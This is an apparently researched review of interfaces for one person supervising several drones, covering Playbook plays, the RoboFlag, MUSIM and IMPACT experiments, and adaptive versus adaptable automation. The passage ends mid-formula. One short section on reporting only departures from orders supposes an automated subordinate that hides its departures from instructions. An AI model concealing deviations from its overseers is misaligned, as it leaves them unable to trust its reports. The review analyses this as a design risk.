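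When flying by hand, the pilot can't look away for long because every stick movement affects the aircraft at once. With the noodle, the pilot uses the same stick to specify a minute or more of flight, inspects the path, commits to it and turns to another aircraft. The confirmation switch works much like Miller's Approval grade, because the autopilot doesn't follow the new path until the pilot accepts it. A noodle also allows smooth curves of any radius, whereas ordinary route planners usually join waypoints with straight lines and require many separate selections.

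### What the evaluations of FLEX-IT can support

The project team first showed storyboards and a demonstration to 19 operators of uncrewed aircraft and collected their ratings and comments. According to Ruff and Calhoun, the operators found the approach promising, with intuitive controls and easy movement between levels. In an evaluation reported in the US Air Force patent, pilots gave the noodle one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale for how likely it was to help them control several aircraft. They suggested using it to steer around an area that had suddenly become restricted. One pilot said it would have been useful on a mission he had just flown with a single aircraft.

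Working operators' opinions help show whether a tool fits the job, and operators can spot problems its designers missed. But a demonstration shows a tool at its best, and people tend to be polite about a prototype when its developers are asking the questions. The operators were also predicting how useful FLEX-IT would be in future missions. In a controlled comparison, the same pilots would fly matched missions with FLEX-IT and with an ordinary interface, in varied order, and researchers would count the errors, delays and missed events with each.

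Calhoun and colleagues then had pilots and video-game players use the four modes in a laptop simulation. In 90-minute sessions, participants described their thoughts aloud as they worked and answered questionnaires. The researchers again called the interface promising, though Ruff and Calhoun add that it needed to be more flexible and easier to use. This method is good for finding where people get stuck, but it measures workload poorly because talking also takes attention. Without a second interface for comparison, it also can't show that FLEX-IT improves performance.

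The only striking number comes from a small experiment on how long people took to set paths with the noodle. They typically needed less than a minute. The researchers compared these times with an estimate of how long a pilot would have spent flying the same paths by hand, and calculated a saving in attention of about 90 percent:

$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{\text{time to set the path}}{\text{time to fly the path}}$$

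Spending one minute to set a path that takes ten minutes to fly saves 1 − 1/10, or 90 percent. The one minute was measured, but the ten minutes are hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on the length of the path. A minute spent setting a path that takes four minutes to fly would save 75 percent. The patent also describes setting a path as about ten times faster than "existing methods", which is the same ratio, but it explains only the comparison with estimated flying time. Many existing methods already use waypoints and an autopilot, so they don't require a pilot to steer for ten minutes.

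The calculation also leaves out any attention the pilot gives the aircraft after setting the path, although according to the patent, pilots would still check on their aircraft from time to time. Suppose they spent ten seconds on this in every minute of a ten-minute flight. The noodle would then take 60 seconds to set and 100 seconds to supervise, or 160 in total. That is about 73 percent less than 600 seconds of steering by hand, and about 27 percent less than the 220 seconds required by a waypoint planner that took two minutes to set and needed the same checks.

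## Do plays help one person supervise several vehicles?

A person who supervises several drones has to divide attention among them. Suppose it takes $s$ seconds to give a drone its orders, and the drone can then fly unattended for $n$ seconds. Robotics researchers call these the service time and the neglect time. While one drone flies unattended, the operator can serve the others, so the most drones that one person can keep busy is

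$$N = 1 + \frac{n}{s}$$

If setting waypoints takes 10 seconds and then keeps a drone busy for 30, one person can manage four drones. A play that takes 10 seconds to call and then keeps the drone busy for 70 raises the limit to eight. But if the play fits the situation poorly and the operator has to step in after 20 seconds, the limit drops to three, one fewer than with waypoints.

These limits are optimistic because they leave out the time it takes to look at a drone's pictures and remember what it was doing. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which people controlling two to four drones had trouble following three or more sources of information and so didn't make full use of their aircraft.

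Plays might also help vehicles work together. *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, a paper on urban search and rescue robots, describes how hard it is to coordinate a team by giving orders to one robot at a time. The operator has to predict what several joint activities will require, and can easily get this or the timing wrong. With a play, the operator can give the whole team its orders at once.

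### Capture the flag

The first experimental evidence came from *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005). Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, including Christopher Miller, ran three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulation in which two equal teams of robots play capture the flag. One person led a team of up to eight robots through a simple form of Playbook. Depending on the condition, participants could call plays, steer robots by placing waypoints, or do both. With both available, a participant might call a play that sends three robots towards the flag, and place waypoints for a fourth that has run into defenders.

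In the first experiment, the opposing team attacked or defended unpredictably, so a fixed routine that worked against a defensive opponent might fail against one that attacked. The delegation interface increased the share of missions participants won and reduced the time they took.

The second experiment compared the flexible interface with restricted ones. Participants did better when they could use both plays and waypoints, though they rated the workload slightly higher. The extra decision they had to make each time may explain the higher rating.

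The third experiment tested eight interfaces, which varied in abstraction (how broad an order the participant could give) and aggregation (whether a play could go to one robot or to several). Participants again did better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots, but not when they had eight.

That last result is a concern because the interface is meant to let one person control five or more drones. One likely reason is that a person with eight robots has little time to steer any of them by waypoints, so the option of manual control adds little. But the opposing team also grew to eight, so the game may have become too hard for any interface to make much difference.

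Parasuraman and colleagues also built a task-network model of RoboFlag. Such a model represents a person's work as a network of small tasks and simulates it many times, randomly drawing how long each task takes and what happens next. The RoboFlag tasks involve recognising the situation, deciding what to do or operating the controls, and an important input is the probability that the person will have to intervene manually. The model's estimates of how workload changed between interfaces closely matched the participants' results. But analysts had worked out the tasks from experimental data on the same game, so the match is less impressive than a correct prediction about a new game would be.

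### Plays without a way out

These experiments did not show how much of the benefit came from the plays and how much from being free to abandon them. *Human control of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman, 2006) partly answers this. Twelve people played RoboFlag with five interfaces and teams of four, six or eight robots. Each person completed 75 trials, or five per combination of interface and team size if the trials were evenly spread.

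Participants who could use only plays were slower than those who controlled the robots manually. Those who could choose freely between the two did better, but the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. An experiment with 12 people can easily miss a real benefit, but the small sample less readily explains why participants were slower with plays alone. If plays helped simply by saving work, those participants should have been faster.

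RoboFlag players responded more slowly just after switching strategies, as people do in many laboratory tasks when they switch from one task to another. The slowdown was larger when they had only plays than when they had the flexible interface. With the flexible interface, a player can send one robot somewhere else immediately instead of having to find another play that does roughly the right thing.

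Together with the second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, this suggests that operators benefited mainly from being able to leave a play that didn't fit the situation. A designer who removed the manual controls to simplify the station might therefore remove most of the benefit.

The comparison favours flexible interfaces in one respect. They offer everything that the restricted ones offer, so a participant who always chose well and instantly could never do worse with them. The experiments therefore test whether people choose well enough to make up for the time and effort of choosing. They apparently did with four robots, but with eight the benefits of choosing roughly equalled the time and effort it took.

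### Three drones on the MUSIM simulator

The US Army developed MUSIM, a simulated control station for several drones, and researchers used it to test plays on tasks closer to military work. An early experiment by Fern and Shively (2009) compared three ways of giving orders. The table shows how a participant attacked a target with each.

| Way of giving orders | Steps |
|---|---|
| Tools | Arm the laser, mark the target with it, send the coordinates to the armed drone, switch drones, arm the missile, fire |
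| Scripts | Select the laser script, switch drones, arm the weapons, fire |
| Plays | Select the "prosecute target" play, fire |

With plays, participants reacted fastest, scored more correct hits on a secondary task and rated their workload lowest. These gains are useful but expected, because the designer wrote the play for exactly the task in the experiment and reduced six steps to two. The experiment gives little evidence of whether plays help when a target calls for something slightly different.

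Shaw and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Benefits and Potential Costs of Automation Delegation*, had participants control three drones on MUSIM with access to different levels of delegation, while events arrived at a low or high rate. The study also included an unexpected event that the broader orders didn't suit and that participants had to handle manually. Participants performed best at both rates, and reacted fastest to the unexpected event, when they could use the broadest orders and also return to manual control.

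Plays may have left people enough spare attention to notice the event sooner, although one could reasonably have expected those who relied on plays to be the slowest to take over. Like the RoboFlag results, the finding suggests that much of the benefit comes from flexibility. But it rests on very few responses from each person, because repeating an event soon makes it expected.

### When no play fits

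Miller's group studied this problem for the Army under the name "non-optimal play environments", meaning situations for which there is no play, or only one that fits poorly. A missing play is easier to recognise than a poor fit. An operator who wants a drone to follow a boat, and finds nothing about boats on the menu, knows at once that the job will have to be done by hand. But an operator might call "overfly target" to photograph a truck, and learn only when the pictures arrive that the drone flew to where the truck had been.

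The group was concerned about four ways in which plays might make matters worse:

- Complacency: the operator stops checking whether the play is working.
- Expectation: the operator assumes that events will follow the usual course of the play, and is slow to notice when they don't.
- Loss of training: the operator has practised calling plays and has had too little practice at doing the work manually.
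- Automation bias: the operator accepts what the software proposes despite evidence against it.

Loss of training differs from the others because it impairs the operator's response after they have noticed the problem. An experiment that measures only the total time to deal with a misfit doesn't show whether the operator noticed late or noticed at once and then fumbled with the controls. A clearer display of what the play is doing might help an operator who notices late, but one who fumbles with the controls needs regular practice with manual control.

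The group ran three experiments on these dangers. Shaw and colleagues found quick reactions, which are evidence against serious complacency, at least within one session. Fern and colleagues cite this research among studies in which plays improved performance and workload compared with manual control or with automation of single drones.

Complacency did appear in a different system. *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) describes earlier work in a simulated fighter cockpit, where the pilot gave one complex order to a whole team of uncrewed aircraft and software on the aircraft negotiated how to divide the tasks. The high level of autonomy and the team's complicated behaviour reduced the pilots' situation awareness and control, and led to complacency. A pilot who has never seen a plan for the team's behaviour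 has little to check it against. Playbook and similar interfaces may avoid some of this trouble because the operator knows the play and can inspect the plan, but only if the operator has time to look.

This evidence does not settle whether plays weaken manual skill in the long run. In a laboratory, participants usually learn to control the vehicles manually shortly before the test, so their skill has no time to fade. A crew that has to steer by hand after six months of calling plays may have lost some skill, and measuring any loss would require testing the same people repeatedly over those months.

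### Two people sharing a group of drones

The later MUSIM experiment by Fern and colleagues is one of the most fully reported tests of plays, and its results are less favourable. Six pairs of friends or co-workers, all men aged 19 to 25 who played video games at least ten hours a week, shared a group of three or five drones. One partner watched a building in a city and the other a road in the suburbs. They had to mark civilian vehicles and track military ones. If a gun appeared on a military vehicle, they had to confirm it with a second drone and then attack the vehicle. They also answered text messages.

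Each pair worked in three conditions. In the manual condition, they set the flight paths and pointed the cameras themselves. In the tools condition, they also had three camera aids, which showed where each drone's camera was pointed, kept the same area in view as a drone moved, and linked several cameras together. In the plays condition, they could order a drone to watch a place, patrol a route, or prepare an attack. The attack play locked the camera on the target and put the laser and a weapon on standby, but the participant still had to fire.

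| Measure | Manual | Tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles attacked correctly | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
| Time to attack in the city | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Time to answer a message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |
| Overall score | 61.6% | 47.5% | 66.2% |

Plays almost halved the time attacks took in the city, though not on the road. They also helped participants mark more civilian vehicles. But participants with plays answered fewer messages than those working manually, and they were no better at tracking military vehicles. Workload ratings were about the same in all three conditions, near the middle of the scale.

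The overall score gave more points to the more important tasks. It was highest with plays, and the report's summary presents this as better performance overall. But the difference between plays and manual control was not statistically significant. It was also small. In a mission with three armed vehicles, seven other military vehicles to track, 30 civilian vehicles and six messages, a perfect score would be

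$$3 \times 50 + 7 \times 20 + 30 \times 5 + 6 \times 10 = 500$$

points. The advantage of 4.6 percentage points is therefore worth 23 points, slightly more than the 20 that a participant earned for tracking one military vehicle.

One explanation is that the participants didn't have enough drones to need much help. Even with five drones, a pair had an average of two and a half per person, which many people can control with waypoints. Pairs scored 61.7 percent with five drones and 55.2 percent with three, and this gain was about the same whichever way they gave orders. Plays might have shown a clearer benefit if each person had been responsible for six or eight drones, though the last RoboFlag experiment gives some reason to doubt it.

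A modest benefit would also be hard to detect with only six independent teams. The analysis treated the 12 people as independent, even though partners shared drones and could affect each other's scores.

Users' opinions of a tool can be a poor guide to whether it improves their performance. Participants rated the tools 6.75 out of 7 for usefulness, the same as the plays, but scored 14 percentage points lower with the tools than with no aid. One participant described developing a strategy for each tool, which may have felt productive even while armed vehicles were driving past.

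### IMPACT and a dozen vehicles

The US Air Force Research Laboratory led the development of the largest play-based control station in this line of research. IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) lets one person defend a simulated military base with a mixture of air, ground and sea-surface vehicles. Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, explain what happens when the operator calls a play to watch a building from the air:

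1. An intelligent agent recommends a vehicle, considering how soon it can arrive and how much fuel it will use.
2. A planning program works out the best route, avoiding areas where the vehicle may not fly.
3. A monitoring program follows the play's progress and warns the operator if, for example, the vehicle will be late.

An operator in a hurry can choose just the type of play and its location and leave the other details to the software. Monitoring matters because it helps the operator notice when a play no longer fits the situation, but it is a weak point of Playbook itself.

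In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report that evaluations supported the effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles. By the formula at the start of this section, a person can keep 12 vehicles busy only if each can work unattended for 11 times as long as it takes to give it an order. If an order takes 15 seconds, each vehicle must work unattended for two minutes and 45 seconds. This is probably easier when guarding a base than when capturing a flag, since many of the vehicles can patrol until something happens.

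IMPACT combines plays with a route planner, a vehicle recommender, a monitor and several new displays, so the number of vehicles, though impressive, doesn't show how much the plays contributed. To measure the plays' effect, researchers would have to give some operators the same software without plays. The first evaluation had seven participants, according to Heilemann and colleagues. That is enough to find awkward parts of a design but far too few for this comparison.

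A later study tested IMPACT's Task Manager, a window that lists the operator's tasks by priority and shows who is responsible for each. Twelve participants worked with a human teammate and 12 with an autonomous one. On average, they rated the Task Manager 4.38 out of 5 for overall look and feel and 4.46 for how well it set priorities. But they wanted to see finished tasks without opening a second window, and a clearer connection between tasks and plays.

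The second request points to a drawback of play calling that would have been hard to detect in the smaller experiments. A play is a means of completing a task, and one task may need several plays. An operator supervising a dozen moving vehicles can know that a patrol play is running but forget what it was for. In response, Frost and colleagues gave each task and its plays a shared colour, but had not yet tested whether this helped.

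Military researchers from several allied countries also extended the station into Allied IMPACT, which combined software from their laboratories. They used it with real vehicles at the Autonomous Warrior exercise in Australia in 2018.

### One order for four robots

In May 2025, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues presented *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, a pilot study by the US Military Academy at West Point that tested a simpler group order. They asked 22 cadets, staff and faculty members to move four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation. The robots had to stop at three lines, where the participant radioed for permission to continue. In one condition, the participant placed a waypoint for every robot at every line, 12 in all. In the other, the participant placed one waypoint at each line and the robots arranged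 themselves.

Group orders cut the number of waypoints from 12 to three but saved no time. Missions took an average of 4.32 minutes with group orders and 4.05 with individual ones. The differences in mission time, perceived workload and ease of use were not significant. The robots had to drive the same distance and wait for the same permissions either way, so faster orders probably couldn't shorten the mission much.

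Participants kept the formation significantly better with group orders, scoring 12 points out of 12 compared with an average of 9.45. The software maintained a perfect wedge by itself, so this score measures the program more than the participants. Participants also answered more awareness questions correctly, 92.8 percent compared with 87.6. This result is more informative, though some questions were as simple as whether the team had five robots. The two conditions also used different mapping programs to place the waypoints, which could explain part of the difference in awareness.

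### How far the results apply to trained crews

Heilemann and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about professionals. Eight experienced German Air Force aircrew, four from the Tornado and four from the Eurofighter, directed three uncrewed combat aircraft from a simulated fighter. They could assign a task to one aircraft, or give the team a complex task that a planning program divided into parts, much as Playbook divides a play. For comparison, they also flew missions in which they arranged the whole schedule themselves.

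The eight participants gave orders an average of 0.9 seconds faster with the planner than with manual scheduling (95 percent confidence interval, 0.28 to 1.62 seconds). The researchers excluded orders that took longer than 20 seconds, most of which came from manual scheduling, so the average probably understates the planner's advantage. They also treated more than 400 orders as independent, even though only eight people gave them, which makes the interval narrower than it should be.

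The long delays occurred mainly when a new task affected others already in the plan. Suppose one aircraft must photograph a missile site before a second attacks it. Giving the first aircraft an extra job on the way delays both the photograph and the attack. A pilot scheduling by hand has to notice this and change both timelines, while the planner moves the attack automatically. The planner also flagged conflicts. Pilots took about 20 seconds to find and correct a mistake with its help, compared with about 180 seconds without it, though there were only five mistakes altogether.

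In complex situations that needed several aircraft, the pilots gave a team order 81 percent of the time. For single tasks, they mostly preferred to choose the aircraft and the task's place in that aircraft's schedule themselves, even though the planner could have done both. Individual pilots had different habits, and the same settings would not have suited them all. This mix of delegation is close to how Playbook's developers hoped people would delegate.

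The team orders produced 105 tasks for individual aircraft, and the pilots reassigned only nine of them. The planner had given all nine to the pilot's own fighter, and the three pilots concerned did not want to do them personally. These corrections show that pilots could overrule the planner when they disagreed with it, but not that they checked every assignment. Pilots would easily notice a task assigned to their own aircraft, but they might have missed a poor choice between two uncrewed aircraft.

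Plays could be either more or less valuable to trained crews than to the gamers and volunteers in the other experiments. Trained crews would know the plays better and recognise sooner when a play doesn't suit the situation, but they would also be better at manual control, which raises the standard that plays have to beat. The saving in steps should carry over to professionals fairly well, since anyone can select one command faster than six. The number of vehicles that one person can manage is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on how often each vehicle needs attention, which differs greatly between a game of capture the flag, a quiet base and a contested city.

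Tests outside the laboratory have so far mostly been demonstrations. In April 2009, at Fort Ord in California, an operator used plays to direct a small uncrewed helicopter, a ground rover and two simulated drones. Another trial at Fort Hunter Liggett in May 2011 used two real and two simulated aircraft, with plays for patrolling a route, supporting a convoy and helping troops under fire. These demonstrations show that plays can direct real machines, but not that they help the operator more than another interface would.

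The short missions may limit the evidence more than the choice of participants does. In the shared-drone experiment, each mission lasted eight minutes and something happened every few seconds. RoboFlag's opponents kept changing their behaviour, so players had constant practice at abandoning plays that had stopped working. A crew watching a road for six hours may call the same play throughout and see it work every time. When it finally fails, the crew will be less prepared to notice and take over than a student who did so a few minutes earlier.

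## What is the trade-off between workload and unpredictability?

Plays let one person supervise more vehicles because the software makes decisions that the operator would otherwise have to make, and the operator may not foresee all of them. Miller and Parasuraman treat this as part of a trade-off among competence (how well the person and the machine do the job together), workload (how much effort the job takes the person), and unpredictability (how hard it is for the person to foresee what the machine will do). They argue that to gain competence, either the person has to spend more effort directing the machine, or the machine has to decide more for itself and so becomes harder to predict.

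Suppose a mission takes 20 decisions per drone, such as its altitude and the order of its targets, and the operator has time to make 20 in total. With three drones there are 60 decisions, so either the operator finds time for another 40 or the software makes them.

If the level of automation can change during the mission, someone or something also has to decide what it should be. An adaptive system leaves that decision to the software, which makes the system less predictable, while an adaptable system leaves it to the operator, which adds to the operator's workload.

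The trade-off is looser than this arithmetic suggests, because operators can sometimes predict decisions they didn't make. If a drone always takes the shortest route, anyone with a map can predict its path. A planner that weighs fuel, weather and threats may choose better routes that are harder to predict. A clear display can reduce both workload and unpredictability, while a bad system can be laborious to instruct and still do something unexpected. The trade-off applies most strictly once designers have made the easy improvements.

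People may also accept some unpredictability in return for better decisions. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, studied the effects of both qualities in interfaces that change themselves. Users were much more satisfied when the changes were more predictable and more accurate. Greater accuracy also improved their performance and led them to use the adaptive features more. But a drone's mistake may be impossible to undo, unlike a wrong guess in ordinary software, which usually delays the user by a few seconds.

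### The case against automation that changes itself

Charles Billings and David Woods objected in 1994 that adaptive automation could make systems less predictable, a criticism that *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming* acknowledges. The operator of a static system has to know what the machine does at one setting, but adaptive automation also requires the operator to know which setting is active and what would change it.

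The drone station with the queue trigger shows how easily an operator can lose track of what the software is doing. The software starts entering labels itself when more than ten pictures are waiting and goes back to suggesting them when fewer than three are. An operator who finishes a radio call and sees five pictures in the queue can't tell which of the two it is doing, because that depends on whether the queue was recently above ten. The gap between the thresholds stops the station from switching back and forth, but it also makes the queue length ambiguous. A wrong guess either leaves pictures waiting, because the operator thinks the software is entering labels, or lets labels go out unchecked, because the operator thinks it is only suggesting them.

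The operator is also responsible for a division of tasks chosen by someone else's rule. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, measured some of the consequences with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each aviator responded to warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a drifting circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks, all at once. The software estimated workload from a model covering all 192 combinations of task states. When the estimate was too high or too low, the software picked the task whose transfer to or from automation should help most. In some sessions it transferred the task itself, and in others it recommended the transfer and the aviator decided.

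The aviators understood the situation considerably better when they made the decision themselves. They also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time watching tasks the software had taken over. Watching an automated task wastes much of the benefit, because the operator still gives it attention. The software could look up the next five seconds of work in the scenario file, so it probably timed its changes better than a real system could, and badly timed changes might disturb people more.

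Vogl and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Chen and Barnes on the control of uncrewed aircraft, which found that forced transfers made people less willing to rely on the automation even when it performed well.

### The case against leaving the change to the operator

Controlling the level of automation takes effort, often when the operator has least to spare. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller accepts that more detailed orders take more effort. Calling a play is very quick, adding instructions takes longer, and reviewing or negotiating the plan takes longer still. But the review shows the supervisor what the subordinate is going to do and may improve the plan. Operators can therefore make the automation more predictable by taking more time over instructions and review, but if they take too much, the automation no longer helps them. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*,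 Miller points out that delegation saves no work unless the supervisor hands over some authority to decide.

Deciding not to change anything also takes effort. An operator who considers handing the pictures to the software, but concludes that it would process them badly, has still spent several seconds deciding.

A worse problem is that overloaded people may not notice that they are overloaded, because judging how well they are coping takes attention that the overload has used up. An operator absorbed in steering one drone around an obstacle may not look at the picture queue, and so may not see a reason to ask for help. A trigger that counts the pictures in the queue works however busy the operator is. In the extreme case, the operator can't decide anything. Vogl and colleagues cite Casner and Schooler's argument that automatic takeovers can be a vital safety net when a pilot is incapacitated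 or slow to respond.

This objection is strongest for sudden emergencies. When a busy period is foreseeable, the operator can give the order early. The drone operator knows when the aircraft will reach the town and could tell the software a minute beforehand to start labelling pictures. Direct comparisons of adaptive and adaptable automation are needed to show whether the added workload or the unpredictability is the bigger problem in practice.

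### Similar and mixed levels

In the Air Force experiments with the ALOA simulator, participants allocated targets and rerouted aircraft. The experimenters set the automation for each task to a low level, at which the participant made more of the selections by hand, or a high level, at which the software carried out many of the steps. Participants worked faster in the two combinations where the tasks had similar levels than in the two where the levels were mixed. This suggests that some of the slowdown comes from the combination of levels itself, regardless of who chose it.

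The level of automation for routing affected how long participants took on allocation, so automation did more than save steps within its own task. Because participants had reported a fairly low workload, the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Performance was again better when the two tasks had similar levels of automation.

Ruff and Calhoun attribute the difference to mode errors. A participant who has just watched the software complete most of an allocation might expect it to do the same with the route, and wait for a step it won't take. This is plausible, but they inferred the mode errors from the difference in performance. The difference could also arise because switching between ways of working takes time, even for someone who knows the settings perfectly well, as it did for RoboFlag players who had just changed strategy. A clearer display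 of the current level would help with mode errors but not with the time needed to switch.

The repeat experiment also varied the reliability of the automated router. Participants at the high level of automation missed an error after a series of correct routes, apparently out of complacency. When the router was less reliable, they did better at the low level, where they were more involved in the work. Making all the levels similar is therefore not enough, because two highly automated tasks may cause few mode errors but still leave people ill-prepared to catch a wrong route. The missed error also complicates the idea that predictability is always good, since the run of correct routes gave participants a reason to stop checking.

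In a third version of the experiment, the aids for both tasks were fallible, and participants had to inspect each route on the map rather than only confirm its details, as before. One task's level of automation again affected performance on others.

These results are evidence against changing the automation level of one task at a time, because the operator is left with mixed levels whether an automatic trigger or the operator makes the change. With five tasks and three levels, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible arrangements if each task can change separately, but only three if they all change together. An operator who made the changes has some advantage, because people remember their own choices better, but that advantage shrinks after an hour of interruptions, and a colleague who takes over the station doesn't have it. Ruff and Calhoun warn that raising a level to relieve an overloaded operator,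 or lowering one to prevent complacency, may do more harm than good if it causes confusion about the settings.

The levels in these experiments differed between tasks but did not change in response to the participant. When later ALOA experiments adapted only the image-analysis task, participants did better than with a constant level, so changing one task alone can still help. Image analysis was a fairly separate job, whereas allocation and routing came one after the other, so mixed levels may matter most for closely linked tasks.

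It is also unclear what makes two levels of automation similar when the tasks differ. Choosing among three routes may take much more thought than choosing among three allocations, although both aids offer "alternatives". The experiments do not show whether a small difference between two intermediate levels would cause problems.

For now, a cautious designer would offer a few settings that change linked tasks together. A play can do this because one order covers a group of subtasks. But Miller's scheme also lets each subtask have a different grade of authority, which would bring back the mixed arrangements.

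### Reporting only what departs from the order

A common answer to unpredictability is transparency, which means showing the operator what the automation is doing and why. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that showing everything makes no sense, because an operator who kept track of it all would usually save no mental work. He proposes that the operator's instructions should determine what the automation reports. Agreement on a task gives the operator and the automation shared expectations about actions and results, so the automation can concentrate on reporting departures from them.

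Suppose an operator tells a drone to photograph a bridge by noon, stay north of the railway and land with a fifth of its fuel left. The drone has little to report as long as it stays within those limits. If 12 drones each make a decision every ten seconds, they make 72 decisions a minute. If one decision in a hundred leads to a departure from an order, the operator receives fewer than one report a minute.

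The order also helps when something goes wrong. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller points out that a supervisor can compare the result with the order and ask whether the subordinate received it, understood its terms as the supervisor meant them, and could carry it out.

The experiment with Army aviators gives this argument some support. In half of the sessions, the display showed more about the state of the automation and the reasons for its actions. Vogl and colleagues expected this to reduce workload, but workload increased. The aviators also understood and anticipated the situation better with the plainer display, and their trust did not increase significantly with the extra information, which they had to follow while doing four other tasks. However, the experiment did not test a display that reported only departures.

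Explanations can still be worth the attention they take. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately. Letting people choose how much information to see made them no more accurate than showing them a fixed amount. Vogl's group recommends showing explanations on demand or only in certain phases of a flight. This may well protect the operator's attention, but Tatasciore's result gives little reason to expect that the choice itself will improve decisions.

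Reporting only departures from what the operator expects fails when the order is too vague to create an expectation. If the operator said only "photograph the bridge", the drone will not report a route over a crowded market, because the order set no expectation about the route. Short orders save time partly by leaving out such details, so the operator may later lose some of that time to surprises. Miller concedes that, in any moderately complex system, explicit instructions and unstated background rules can combine to produce unexpected results.

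A plan can also go perfectly after the reason for it has disappeared. If a drone is sent to photograph a truck at a crossroads and the truck drives away, the drone can still arrive on time, photograph the empty road and report nothing unusual. Silence may mean that all is well or that the radio link has failed, which is one reason to keep some routine updates, like those that Miller's senior anaesthetist receives.

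The method also relies on subordinates reporting honestly whether they followed instructions. Miller observed in 2014 that no machine had yet deliberately misled a supervisor about this. Honest reporting was a safe assumption for the route planners of the time, but the method would fail if a subordinate hid its departures from instructions.

When adaptive automation changes what it is doing, the operator has no instruction to check the change against, unless they agreed to the trigger beforehand. For example, an operator who has told the station to take over the labelling whenever more than ten pictures are waiting knows what to expect, though not exactly when it will happen.

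### When delegating saves time

Delegating a task saves the operator time if

$$i + c + p\,r < m$$

Here $i$ is the time spent giving the order, $c$ the time spent checking the plan and its progress, $p$ the chance that the task goes wrong, $r$ the time needed to fix it, and $m$ the time the operator would take to do the task by hand. The table applies this to three invented cases, with all times in seconds.

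| Task and order | By hand ($m$) | Order ($i$) | Checks ($c$) | Expected repairs ($p \times r$) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph a bridge, short order | 180 | 15 | 40 | 10% × 200 = 20 | 105 |
| Photograph a bridge, detailed order | 180 | 60 | 40 | 2% × 200 = 4 | 76 |
| Turn a camera to the next street | 25 | 10 | 10 | 10% × 50 = 5 | 0 |

Delegating the camera movement saves no time, because giving the order and making the checks takes at least as long as moving the camera by hand. For the bridge, the detailed order makes the drone more predictable but takes 45 seconds longer to give. It lowers the chance of failure by eight percentage points, so it saves time on average only if a failure adds more than 45 ÷ 0.08 = 562.5 seconds, or a little over nine minutes.

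Checking can also take more time than the automation saves, as it did for participants routing aircraft in the first ALOA experiment. The same calculation helps explain why people stop checking. Suppose the operator gives the short order and never checks it, and an unnoticed failure adds 600 seconds because the drone has to fly the mission again. With a 10 percent chance of failure, the expected time is 15 + 60 = 75 seconds, the same as with checks. If the chance falls to 5 percent, the expected time is 45 seconds without checks and 65 with them. The more reliable the aid, the more efficient it seems to skip the checks, as the participants who missed the router error may have found. Comparing expected times is reasonable when the worst result is a second flight, but not when a missed error could send a weapon to the wrong building.

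The formula also values every second equally. An operator with only 20 spare seconds in the next minute can give the 15-second order but not the 60-second one, and must leave most of the checking until later. An adaptive system saves the operator the time spent giving the order but adds the time spent discovering what has changed. If that discovery takes more than 15 seconds, the automatic change takes more of the operator's time than the short order would have, though it may still be worth having for an operator who would never have given the order.

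## Which does better when the two are tested side by side?

Determining whether the operator or the system should change the level of automation requires experiments that give people the same job under both schemes, not time estimates for invented orders. Few such experiments have been done, and in them neither scheme consistently leads to better performance. Operators tend to feel more confident when they control the level, but controlling it takes work, and a system that switches at well-chosen moments can do better.

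### One simulator, two schemes

In 2012 Kidwell, Calhoun, Ruff and Parasuraman compared adaptive and adaptable automation on ALOA, the Air Force's multi-aircraft simulator, with each participant using both. In some trials, the level of automation for image analysis depended on the participant's performance. In others, the participant could change it at any time in an on-screen window.

With adaptable control, participants did slightly better on a separate change-detection task and felt more confident in their decisions, but they reported a higher workload and took slightly longer to analyse images. Ruff and Calhoun, who summarise the performance results without giving figures, think that delegating may keep operators involved and alert to unexpected events. They attribute the slower image analysis to participants having to manage the level of automation.

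The better change detection could also be due to the levels that people chose, rather than to having the choice. If participants chose more automation than the trigger would have given them, they would have had more time to watch for changes. Adding a yoked control group, whose members receive the levels that other participants chose, would separate the two explanations.

### What a dozen people per group can show

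Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) divided 36 people into three groups to run a highly automated process-control simulation. The level of automation changed in response to certain events for the first group and in response to each participant's performance for the second, while the third group set the level themselves. Everyone trained for three hours and then worked a four-hour session, partly in noise and partly in quiet.

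The noise was meant to cause stress. None of the three kinds of control had a clear advantage in performance, although adaptable control should suffer most in noise if choosing a level takes attention that a stressed operator can't spare. People with adaptable control managed the system more actively and reported more self-confidence than the other two groups. The group with the performance trigger reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety.

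A trigger that activates when someone does badly may feel like criticism, which could explain the anxiety. People could also have been anxious because the trigger was not sensitive enough and so rarely changed anything. Adjusting the threshold could fix an insensitive trigger, but it would make matters worse if people disliked the interventions themselves.

As in the ALOA test of timed changes, the lack of a clear winner may only reflect small groups. For two groups of $n$ people each, the smallest true difference that an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

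$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

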